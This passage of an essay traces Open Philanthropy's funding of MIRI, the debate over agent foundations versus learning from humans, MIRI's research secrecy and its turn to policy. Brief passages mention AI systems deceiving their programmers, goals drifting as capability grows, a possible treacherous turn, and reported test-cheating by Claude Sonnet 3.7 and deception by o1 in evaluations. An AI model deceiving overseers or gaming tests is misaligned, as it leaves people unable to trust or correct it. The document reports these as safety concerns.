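Another commenter supported Soares with an example from ordinary software. When several processes use the same data, they can corrupt it by changing it at the same time, or wait for each other forever. Programmers use temporal logic to state precise requirements, for instance that a process will eventually get a resource it needs, and then check their designs against these requirements. Temporal logic covers only one aspect of a program, but programmers still find it useful. A partial theory of reasoning might be useful in the same way, even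 if nobody found the complete description Dewey had in mind.

Dewey was also unsure whether MIRI had particular failures in mind. Soares said it did and gave examples. A system's goal might match its designers' intentions while the system is weak, but stop matching them as it becomes more capable. A system might also deceive its programmers because their false beliefs help it reach its goal. MIRI expected a better general understanding of AI to help with many such failures, and did not try to match each research problem to one of them.

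The longest argument was about whether learning from humans was more promising. Wei Dai, who had followed the work of both MIRI and Christiano, worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had examined it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion online. Christiano replied that his own proposals were much more concrete, which made them easier to criticise, and that MIRI would eventually run into many of the same problems. Logical inductors, for example, have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning systems. Dewey thought Dai's point had some merit, but still found the arguments for Christiano's work more solid, although Christiano was the only person making them.

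Dai's other question was harder to answer, and Dewey's post did not discuss it. If a rival developer uses a powerful but dangerous technique that people disapprove of, a system that follows only human-approved reasoning might lose to the rival's system.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed to an earlier exchange in which Christiano had given his own approach roughly even odds of working and had described MIRI's opinion as "obviously not". This difference may explain most of the dispute about agent foundations, as Dewey suspected. If learning from humans cannot work, Dewey has less reason to lower his estimate from 20 to 10 percent. A 20 percent chance would also justify a much larger effort if no other approach had any chance.

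One commenter noticed that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and that two of them worked at OpenAI, which had itself received a grant. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy might share the advisers' blind spots. Another replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better. That is a good defence of Christiano, but it doesn't show that the advisers were a balanced panel.

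### Four different arguments for the theory

Some of the disagreement arose because people defended the research for different reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, sorted these into four cases:

- **Incidental utility:** the research improves people's understanding of some topics that matter for safety, whether or not other research is more important.
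- **Deconfusion:** nobody can align advanced AI while they are still confused about ideas such as agency, and the research reduces the confusion even if it never leads to an exact theory. MIRI's staff compared the alternative to planning a Moon landing without calculus.
- **Precise specification:** the research will lead to a theory exact enough for people to build an advanced AI system from the ground up and understand how it reasons.
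- **Prediction:** the research will lead to a theory that can roughly predict what any agent will do, including one that developers have trained by methods they don't understand.

Rice and Manheim explained the difference between precise specification and prediction in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict the behavior of AI system x. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system (∃x P(x)). Prediction needs P(x) to be true for every system (∀x P(x)), which is much more demanding.

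Rice and Manheim took Dewey to be criticising precise specification, because he complained that even an exact theory might not help with real systems. His objections could also apply to prediction, though they found no MIRI researcher who had made the case for prediction. However, they quoted Soares's reply to Dewey as an example of deconfusion. Working on MIRI's axioms could therefore help people to think clearly about AI, as Soares argued, even if Dewey was right that nobody will ever run an AI system on them.

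Deconfusion is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of how confused a field is. Critics have raised other objections. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that an inexact theory becomes less reliable with each step between it and its use, and that there are too many steps from MIRI's mathematics to machine learning and then to advanced AI. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, pointed out that other kinds of research reduce confusion too.

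The arguments from deconfusion, precise specification and prediction all imply that this is the most important kind of safety research and that alignment will fail without it. Dewey's recommendation did not require such strong claims, because incidental utility alone can justify funding a small amount of research as part of a varied portfolio. Rice and Manheim found that most people in the debate saw value in such a portfolio.

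### The estimate and the AI of 2026

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems are deep-learning models that developers train partly on human feedback. The technical advisers of 2016 had been surest that MIRI's work would not be useful if AI developed in roughly this way. Developers now train systems first and test their reliability afterwards, roughly as one adviser had expected. Soares had also expected practical AI would not be based on logic, so the success of deep learning did not contradict MIRI's forecast.

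Ngo, who later worked at OpenAI and now does research on agent foundations, looked back at this history in *What just happened?* (2026). He credited Christiano with two good predictions: that developers would come much closer to general intelligence without learning anything fundamentally new about it, and that progress would be far more gradual than Yudkowsky originally expected. Gradual progress favors the kind of approach Dewey preferred, because it gives developers more chances to find and correct problems. A commenter argued in 2017 that MIRI's theory would be more valuable if AI advanced suddenly and people had only one attempt.

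There is little public sign that developers use agent foundations to train or test their models. Researchers still cite it. For example, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) cites *Embedded Agency*, in which Abram Demski and Garrabrant restated many of MIRI's problems. But a citation is weak evidence that anyone has used the results. Ngo is excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both wrongly assumed that an understanding of intelligence would be useful mainly for building AI from scratch. But he presents aligning neural networks this way as a promising strategy, not as something researchers have already achieved.

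Other kinds of theory deal with trained models more directly. Learning theory, for example, starts from how systems learn. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends it as a way to predict and prevent failures such as a model that performs well in training and then acts unsafely in a new setting. Dewey's doubts were about MIRI's kind of theory, which starts from an ideal reasoner.

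Learning from humans has had much more practical success, though not in the form Dewey described. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. But Dewey's hopes for safety depended on people approving the reasoning, and in these comparisons they judge the answers. Ngo argues that this engineering work immediately lost its connection with Christiano's theory of why such systems would be safe.

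Newer training methods have moved further from Dewey's proposal. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) described 2025 as the year of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's final answer is correct. The model can learn any way of reasoning that leads to correct answers, even if a person would not approve of the steps. Dewey had contrasted his proposal with this sort of training.

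The people who work on these models have only partial confidence in them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), alignment has improved as models have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, listed bad signs from earlier reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on software tests and the frequent deception by OpenAI's o1 in evaluations. Leike thought the problem looked increasingly solvable, but said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, "We have to actually keep doing the work to get it done."

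These are opinions, some from people whose employer sells the models, and they fall well short of the confidence Dewey hoped for. The deception also resembles one of the failures Soares listed in 2017. MIRI deserves some credit for that prediction, but it doesn't show that MIRI had a theory that would solve the problem.

Developers don't use MIRI's theory, but that doesn't show that Dewey was right. His 10 percent estimate was for a mature theory, and agent foundations never became one. MIRI itself later took a pessimistic view of its research. Even if a mature theory had not helped much, that one result could hardly show whether 10 percent was the right number. The result had a 90 percent chance on Dewey's estimate, which is only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times its chance on an estimate of 50 percent, and slightly less than its 99 percent chance on an estimate of 1 percent.

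The shortcomings of human feedback also don't show that Dewey was wrong. Developers have not really tried the method he had in mind, at least as their main way of training, and its problems help MIRI's case only if MIRI's theory could do better. Dewey wrote that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about MIRI's theory, but also more pessimistic about technical alignment research in general. Good behavior by current models doesn't settle the question either, because it can't rule out a treacherous turn by more powerful ones.

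The success of deep learning should lower Dewey's estimate, and the weaknesses of human feedback should raise it. By a rough calculation, the first effect is probably larger. Dewey wrote that much of his confidence that the theory would apply came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017. Suppose he thought this 50 percent likely, and gave the theory a 40 percent chance of applying if AI took a different form and a 10 percent chance if it did not, which averages to his 25 percent. If advanced AI is deep learning, only the 10 percent remains. Applying the 80 percent rate of significant help implied by his other figures gives 8 percent, which is below his original 10 percent even if all other alignment research contributes nothing. The result would reverse if he had given the theory more than a 12.5 percent chance of applying to deep learning.

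## The committee grants of 2019 and 2020

Open Philanthropy named only one investigator, Nick Beckstead, for the 2017 grant. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support decided the amounts of the next two grants, which totaled $10,356,250, about 71 percent of the general support Open Philanthropy recommended for MIRI. Open Philanthropy wrote on both grant pages that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, but its yearly support for MIRI more than tripled between 2018 and 2020.

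### How the committee set a figure

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the members as staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations concerned, but does not name them. Members read material that the organisations had submitted and met to discuss it, including how much more money each group could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, and could vote to save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these votes to set the size of each grant.

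Suppose five members each divide $20 million, and their figures for MIRI are $0, $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $11 million. The average is $3 million, although four of the five wanted to give less. A majority would have supported no more than $1 million, and a committee that needed everyone's agreement might have given nothing. Averaging lets one enthusiast raise a grant substantially, while a sceptic can only vote for zero. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgment, in keeping with hits-based giving.

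Open Philanthropy had found it hard to decide how much to give these growing organisations. It also felt that, given how much of their funding it provided, it did not understand their strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to hold them to account. It hoped that involving more people would make the decisions less idiosyncratic. It warned other donors that they sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these groups. The committee lasted until February 2022, when two of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking teams replaced it.

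A vote of this kind compares MIRI with the other grantees in the round, so it is hard to read as a judgment of MIRI's research. If the fixed budget doubled and every member kept the same proportions, MIRI's grant would double even if no member's opinion of its work had improved.

### The grants and MIRI's budget

In February 2019 the committee awarded MIRI $2,112,500 over two years, in its first round of grants. MIRI calculated that Open Philanthropy had provided $1.4 million in 2018, including the $150,000 for retraining, and would provide about $2.31 million in 2019, made up of the last $1.25 million of the 2017 grant and half of the new one. The other half, about $1.06 million, would follow in 2020. According to Open Philanthropy, the planned activities included alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

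Open Philanthropy added $540,000 in November 2019 and did not explain why. MIRI probably received the money that year, because it still counted only $1.06 million as remaining for 2020.

The grant of February 2020 was for $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI added the money left from 2019 and divided by two:

($7.70 million + $1.06 million) / 2 = $4.38 million a year

MIRI estimated that this was roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, which implies an average budget of about $7.3 million a year. The new yearly sum was almost three times the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. The difference is smaller as a share of MIRI's budget, because $1.5 million would have been 43 to 48 percent of the budget with the other income MIRI expected in 2016.

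MIRI had grown very quickly. In its 2018 fundraising post, MIRI (2018) gave its spending as $2.1 million in 2017 and $3.5 million in 2018, and expected $4.8 million for 2019. The 2019 figure turned out to be about $6 million, according to MIRI (2019), which planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020. Comparing these budgets with Open Philanthropy's general support gives the following shares, assuming that MIRI received the November addition in 2019:

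| Period | Open Philanthropy's general support | MIRI's budget or spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.25 million | $3.5 million | 36% |
| 2019, as planned at the start of the year | $2.31 million | $4.8 million | 48% |
| 2019, with the November addition | $2.85 million | About $6 million | 47% |
| 2020–2021, yearly average | $4.38 million | About $7.3 million | 60% |

In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. Its share for 2018 was lower because MIRI had outgrown the estimate behind that grant. The committee's first award brought the share back to nearly half. When MIRI's spending rose to $6 million, the share would have fallen to 38 percent without the extra $540,000. A funder that still wanted to pay about half would have given roughly these amounts, though Open Philanthropy did not say that this was why it added the money.

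### Ben Delo's share

The 60 percent for 2020 and 2021 looks like a departure from that aim, but Open Philanthropy may not have intended it. Ben Delo was supposed to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant. Without his share, the grant was $6,243,750, and adding the $1,056,250 left from 2019 gives exactly $7.3 million. MIRI's figures imply a budget of $14.6 million for the two years, so Open Philanthropy's main funders would have paid half and Delo another tenth.

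The implied budget is based on MIRI's rounded figure of 60 percent, so the match may be less exact than it looks. But regardless of the budget, the main funders' share for the two years was exactly five times Delo's, which would be an odd coincidence if nobody had started from percentages. An average of several people's votes would also rarely come to exactly half of a budget. Committee members may have voted in percentages, or their average may have been higher and Open Philanthropy may have applied its usual limit. Open Philanthropy wrote only that the figure came from the committee's aggregated judgments.

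Open Philanthropy had announced that Delo would provide about $5 million a year at first, which it would allocate to work on the long-term future, including AI risk. At the beginning of October 2020, news broke that US authorities had charged BitMEX and several people involved with it, including Delo, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Operations update on donations* (2020). Open Philanthropy dropped the plan and never received any money from him. Moskovitz and Tuna covered his share of the grants, although Good Ventures still lists the smaller figure for MIRI. MIRI lost no funding, and the two main funders paid for about 60 percent of its planned budget.

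### Why the sums grew

MIRI's growth explains most of the increase. The 2017 grant was $1.25 million a year, half of an estimated $2.5 million. Half of $7.3 million is $3.65 million, almost three times as much, and Delo's share of $730,000 a year makes up the rest of the $4.38 million. Open Philanthropy could therefore have arrived at these sums without changing its opinion of MIRI or its rule about its share.

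This does not explain why Open Philanthropy was willing to fund the growth. In 2016 it had turned down a grant that would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth was about to bring the team to 20. MIRI expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021. A rule about the funder's share does not determine how big the group should be, because a grantee can get more money by planning to spend more, provided it can raise the other half. Open Philanthropy did not publish an argument that the next ten researchers would be worth their cost.

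The grant page's statement about the pros and cons doesn't show that committee members had gone back over the arguments of 2016. Members reviewed such pages but did not write them, and the wording was standard. Open Philanthropy used nearly the same sentence for grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community, and again for an office in Oxford that several research groups would share.

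Open Philanthropy had also expected to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two years, in 2018. On the pages for the 2019 and 2020 grants, it gave no results from such a review and referred readers to its past write-ups, the latest from 2017. It did not say whether MIRI had met the 2016 conditions for renewal, or whether Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had changed their minds.

A general increase in Open Philanthropy's giving is not a good explanation. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the organisation was keeping budgets largely level and holding more money in reserve until it was surer of its priorities. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, he still planned to maintain the current level of giving.

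Open Philanthropy did not publish the committee's budget, so it may still have grown. Open Philanthropy lists $2,756,250 for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, close to MIRI's figure for that year, and the centre later received two committee grants totaling $7.5 million. At least one other grantee's awards therefore grew to a similar size, though they may have covered different periods.

The voting method could also have affected the grants if one or two members were much more enthusiastic about MIRI than Beckstead had been. Outsiders can't check this without the individual votes. The shares in the table make a large effect less likely, because support stayed close to half of MIRI's budget under the committee until Delo's money was added.

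### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

In November 2018, three months before the committee's first award, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results to itself. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected the release to make AI safer in some specific way.

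MIRI also announced a new line of research, which it pursued alongside agent foundations. Its staff were writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions about reasoning systems. One aim was to replace gradient descent with a new basis for building AI that people could understand and direct from the start. Gradient descent, the method behind deep learning, reduces a network's errors through repeated small adjustments. MIRI did not expect the replacement to compete with existing methods on speed or ease of use.

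Soares warned that people who were not excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by this work either. He guessed that most outsiders would consider it of only academic interest. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted whether agent foundations mattered for safety, and by this account the new work gave them little reason to change their minds.

One of Soares's reasons for secrecy was that an idea meant to make AI safe might also make it more powerful. He gave two examples to show how hard this is to tell in advance. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower limit for each number, to keep track of how large rounding errors could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish a discovery like that. Probability theory does not by itself enable a computer to recognise a photograph of a cat, but it was central to the development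 of machine learning. Soares thought a real understanding of how to direct an AI system might turn out to be like either one.

Soares also thought that secrecy would help researchers think. Some had been avoiding whole areas because they might come up with something dangerous and would then have to decide what to do with it. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. He did not believe outsiders were missing much, because he thought MIRI's work was still at the stage of Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism. Those notes filled hundreds of pages, and most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell expressed their content in a few equations.

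These are reasonable grounds for delay, but the last is in some tension with the worry about danger. Results too confused to help other safety researchers would probably not have been of much immediate use to anyone building more powerful AI. Soares answered that nobody can predict what an insight will lead to five or ten years later.

He accepted that the drawbacks would be substantial. MIRI would get less feedback from other scientists, find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, and have more trouble raising money, because donors could not see whether the work deserved support. He wrote that MIRI could now accept these drawbacks partly because it was less short of funds than before. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant must have helped ease that shortage.

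The policy made it much harder for Open Philanthropy to evaluate the research as it had in 2016 and 2017, when it relied mainly on experts reading finished papers. For example, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of one of the agent foundations problems, about agents that build successors they can trust. He wrote that the paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Until then, outsiders had only his word for the result, because specialists had no paper to check.

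MIRI still published some of its work. In 2019 its researchers and several colleagues elsewhere released *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, about the possibility that a trained system will pursue goals different from the ones it was trained on. MIRI was very pleased with the discussion the paper started among other researchers. A leading philosophy journal also accepted a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein. Both papers are evidence that MIRI could still do work that outsiders valued, but a donor could learn little from them about the private projects, where much of the new effort was going.

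### The donors' dilemma

In December 2019 MIRI tried to raise $1 million and received $601,120, down from $947,000 in its 2018 campaign and $2.5 million in 2017. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists its policy of secrecy as one of several possible causes. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the secrecy or could no longer compare its work with other places to give. The review also notes that cryptocurrency prices had fallen since 2017, that US tax law had changed, and that the totals always depended heavily on a few large gifts. MIRI did not know how much each of these had mattered.

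One donor, who reviewed the work of AI safety groups every year to help others decide where to give, described the difficulty of funding secret research in 2018. Frauds can take advantage of donors who support anyone claiming to do important secret work, but if donors refuse to fund such work, researchers have a reason to publish dangerous ideas to get funding. A group might also be silent because it has nothing worth publishing, or because its members enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets. The donor had been impressed by MIRI's earlier research and thought its staff were probably sincere, but pointed out in 2019 that talented people working in isolation have often spent years on something pointless.

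MIRI's reply was essentially that its own researchers could see progress. In the 2019 fundraising post, Soares reported feeling less confused each week, and he expected exciting results reasonably soon. He also admitted that progress had been "slower than expected" and that he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion. His candour makes the report more believable, but a group whose approach was wrong could also feel steadily less confused.

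Two months later Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI. MIRI still had to raise the rest of its budget from other donors, but their judgment was now a weaker check on its plans. Besides the money from the campaign, MIRI announced $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also fund work on catastrophic risks. Together these came to about $1 million, while the other donors' 40 percent share of the planned budget was $2.9 million a year. MIRI had reserves for more than a year and may have received other gifts, so its plans were not unrealistic. But Open Philanthropy seems to have calculated its share from what MIRI planned to spend, and many of the other donors MIRI relied on for the rest could not judge the work.

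The donor who described the dilemma suggested that large funders could read the private research and vouch for it. MIRI had done something like this in 2016, when it presented logical induction to Christiano and Dewey in confidence. The committee's members may have had similar access through the material MIRI submitted, but Open Philanthropy has not said whether any of them saw unpublished results. If they did not, they had to judge the private work by their opinion of MIRI's staff and by MIRI's own reports of its progress.

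## Why no further grants followed, and the 2026 gift from Dustin Moskovitz

The February 2020 grant covered two years, so any renewal would have come around the start of 2022. Open Philanthropy's public database lists no further general support for MIRI, and MIRI mentioned no newer grant when it described its finances in 2024 and 2025.

Open Philanthropy did not renew its support for MIRI in early 2022. No public source shows that MIRI asked for another grant or that Open Philanthropy turned one down, and neither organisation has published an explanation. Much of the indirect evidence is about timing. Events of 2023 or later can't explain the decision not to renew, although they may explain why Open Philanthropy did not start giving again.

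### MIRI's verdict on its research

Less than a year after the largest grant, MIRI's leaders lost faith in their main project, a search for an alternative to gradient descent that began in 2017. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, that the project had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders could not help to find out because MIRI had kept the research private.

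Speed was part of the problem, because Soares thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually have succeeded. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for something new. MIRI's leaders considered hosting a wider variety of approaches, or committing to a single new one if they found one they believed in. They were still pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen from other groups, and did not expect their next project to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

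The verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI had continued alongside the private work and which produced its favourite public results of 2020. One was Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, which describes agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. A frame consists of a set of things the agent might do, a set of ways its environment might be, and a table showing the possible world that results from each combination. For example, if the agent can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and it may or may not rain, the table has four worlds. The agent can ensure that it stays dry by taking the umbrella, but it can't ensure that it gets wet, because it may not rain. The same worlds can be arranged into many frames, so what counts as the agent depends on how one divides up the situation.

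The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel. It is for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world, a problem for any agent smaller than the world it lives in. Roughly, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than one, and the agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favorable distribution in the set. For example, the agent may know only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 60 percent of the time. If someone offers to pay $10 on heads for a stake of $4.50, the expected profit is between −$0.50 and $1.50, so the agent declines. This method allows a hypothesis to describe the part of the world the agent understands and leave the rest open.

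That year, a logic journal also published a later version of Kosoy's work on optimal predictors, which Open Philanthropy's experts had given very mixed reviews in 2016. MIRI was therefore still producing the kind of mathematics that Open Philanthropy had first funded, but these results did not address the advisers' doubts about whether it would make AI safer.

In a discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He thought the research push that failed around 2020 and 2021 had also been the right bet, but admitted that it had produced essentially nothing. He is not a neutral judge, but his admission about that larger project makes his praise for agent foundations a little more credible.

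In December 2024 MIRI's official position was that alignment research, both its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", which was a judgment about speed more than quality. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had also found MIRI's progress limited, but its staff, unlike MIRI, saw more promise in other alignment research.

### From research to public warning

MIRI (2024) said it began pulling back from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. For the next two years it looked for better plans, supported its older research on a smaller scale, and debated with other people working on AI risk. It also helped set up an office for other groups, including Redwood Research, which does experimental work on AI safety.

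In 2023 MIRI adopted a new plan, to try to persuade the world's major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Malo Bourgon, who had just become chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that he expected policy and public communication to take priority over research from then on. He thought such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

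Bourgon gave two main reasons for the change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about the public. After Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, people responded more reasonably than MIRI had expected. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

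In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AI to reach general human ability in nine years. If that forecast was right, a theory that might take decades to complete would be of little use. By 2023, most of MIRI's own staff expected a scenario close to the one in which Open Philanthropy's advisers had been most confident that agent foundations would not help.

MIRI's research manager disagreed with the new priorities. The manager supported a short-term push on policy, but thought MIRI was best at research and should keep a substantial research programme. That research could help regulators, for instance by showing how to measure whether a system meets a safety standard, and could draw on MIRI's experience with agent foundations. The manager also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from new regulation over the following one to three years.

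MIRI was still supporting various technical programmes in the spring of 2024, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). At the end of June, Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left to work as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its new strategy. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to this decision, and then on applying for grants and jobs. In August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding yet.

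The team therefore lasted about two and a half years beyond the period of Open Philanthropy's last grant. MIRI had roughly two years of spending in reserve when it closed the team, so it did not close it because the grants had stopped.

### MIRI's finances after 2020

Open Philanthropy provided about 69 percent of MIRI's income in 2020. MIRI reported that December that it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy during the year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on catastrophic risks, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Losing such a large funder would normally put a group in trouble.

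MIRI described its funding situation as good and held no fundraiser that winter. Because its plans were unsettled and it already had strong support, it chose to wait until its plans were firmer before appealing to donors. It did not hold another fundraiser until the end of 2025. Major gifts in 2020 and 2021 increased its reserves, and in boom years it has raised substantial sums from donors who hold cryptocurrency.

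MIRI's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much other money it had. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, fell to $5.4 million in 2022, and was on course for $5.6 million in 2024. Spending in 2021 and 2023 was between the 2020 and 2022 figures, so the total for 2021 to 2024 was between $21.8 million and $26.4 million. MIRI expected to have $16 million left at the end of 2024, so it must have had about $38–42 million in all, counting what it held at the start of 2021 and what came in afterwards.

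The second half of Open Philanthropy's grant accounts for $4.38 million of this. Even if MIRI began 2021 with two years' spending in reserve, about $15 million, it must have received at least another $18 million from other donors and from its investments. It received this money without running a fundraising campaign, and while telling donors that its main research project had failed.

The reserves then began to shrink. MIRI (2025) expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025 and finish the year with $10 million in reserve, not counting gifts from its new campaign. Its target was two years' spending, which it put at $16 million.

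### First-hand accounts

Yudkowsky (2025) gives the closest thing to an account from someone involved. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, from December 2025, he recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person which views would determine MIRI's chances of funding. They named two reports by their colleagues as representative. Ajeya Cotra had estimated in 2020 that there was an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and Joe Carlsmith had put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky understood that MIRI should address its requests to people who held roughly these views.

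He thought both estimates were badly wrong. He accused Carlsmith of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy: dividing an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them together. Six steps assigned a 60 percent chance each combine to less than 5 percent, even if most of the later steps would be nearly certain once the earlier ones had happened.

Yudkowsky did not say that Open Philanthropy had rejected a request, or give a date for the conversation. Carlsmith's report came out in 2021, so if Yudkowsky remembers correctly, the conversation was probably after the last grant. Someone at MIRI would then have been at least thinking about more money from Open Philanthropy. But he was writing from memory several years later, and he asked readers to correct him if Open Philanthropy had let people with other views control substantial funding.

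One reply to Yudkowsky's post argued that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at scenarios in which AI arrived sooner and was more dangerous than the figures he objected to implied. It also said that many of the staff expected transformative AI within 30 years and put the risk above 10 percent. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the post recalled that, as early as 2017, close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff expected it in 10 to 20 years. These are recollections too, and they concern Open Philanthropy's spending in general. None of the replies explains what happened to MIRI's funding.

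Even if Yudkowsky was right about Open Philanthropy's views, those views don't easily explain the end of the grants. A funder who expects transformative AI in 30 years has more reason to support slow theoretical work than one who expects it in ten. A low estimate of the danger makes all research on AI risk less valuable, including the work of the groups that Open Philanthropy went on funding. In 2016 the two organizations already disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's pessimism in MIRI's favor. The disagreement could still have mattered if it affected which research each side thought would help.

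Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy. He wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that since 2010 his own analysis had been that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose nearly all their power. He was less sure after considering other people's opinions. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology in circumstances nobody can foresee. He was speaking for himself and did not discuss the MIRI grants, but at least one person at Open Philanthropy was far more worried than the 5 percent figure would suggest.

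### Why there was no renewal in 2022

The simplest explanation is that MIRI didn't need the money and had no settled plan to spend it on. In December 2020 it told donors that it would come back to them when its plans were firmer, and those plans were not firm until 2023. Open Philanthropy had previously set its grants at about half of what MIRI expected to spend. By 2022 MIRI had cut its spending by 30 percent and could pay for all of it from other sources.

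This can't be the whole explanation unless MIRI also decided not to ask for money. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant in 2016 even though MIRI already had more than a year's spending in reserve, and few charities turn down general support because they already have enough money. Yudkowsky's recollection also suggests that MIRI had not lost interest.

Open Philanthropy may have lost confidence in MIRI, and it had good reason to. It had justified the 2017 grant by arguing that the research had a small chance of great value. That argument could be defended against a lot of outside criticism, but it was much harder to maintain once the researchers themselves had given up on their main project. Open Philanthropy had also made long-term support depend on a stronger case for the research. The review of logical induction had strengthened that case for a time, but MIRI published nothing from its private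 programme that could have done the same.

However, agent foundations was not the project that failed, and a funder who still valued that work could have offered a smaller grant for it. Such a grant would have fitted Dewey's 2017 advice to keep the research going while it produced evidence. Open Philanthropy may have thought that it already had enough evidence, or that MIRI could easily pay for the work itself. Without a statement from the staff who would have made the decision, there is no way to tell whether Open Philanthropy lost confidence or judged that the money would do more good elsewhere.

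A change in how Open Philanthropy made decisions may also have contributed. Two grantmaking teams replaced the committee in February 2022, almost exactly when the last grant ran out. A new request from MIRI would have gone to a team that had not set the earlier amounts, and a single enthusiast could no longer have raised the figure by pulling up the average vote. Renewal would have been less automatic as a result, though nobody has said that the change affected MIRI.

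The evidence for 2022 favors a combination of these explanations. MIRI had money and no plan, so it had little reason to press for a grant, and Open Philanthropy had little reason to offer one. This is enough to explain why no further grants followed, without assuming a dramatic break between the two.

### Why support did not resume

By the end of 2024 MIRI had a plan again, but it said it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also support its work on policy and communications. Full reserves and a lack of plans can no longer explain the absence of grants, at least in 2025, when MIRI was spending down its reserves and preparing to ask the public for $6 million.

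One possible reason is MIRI's new work. Open Philanthropy had argued for funding MIRI mostly on the basis of research, and had said little about whether MIRI would be good at influencing governments. In 2016 it had also worried that MIRI's way of communicating put mainstream researchers off. That was a minor drawback in a group of mathematicians, but it would matter much more in a group whose main job was to persuade people.

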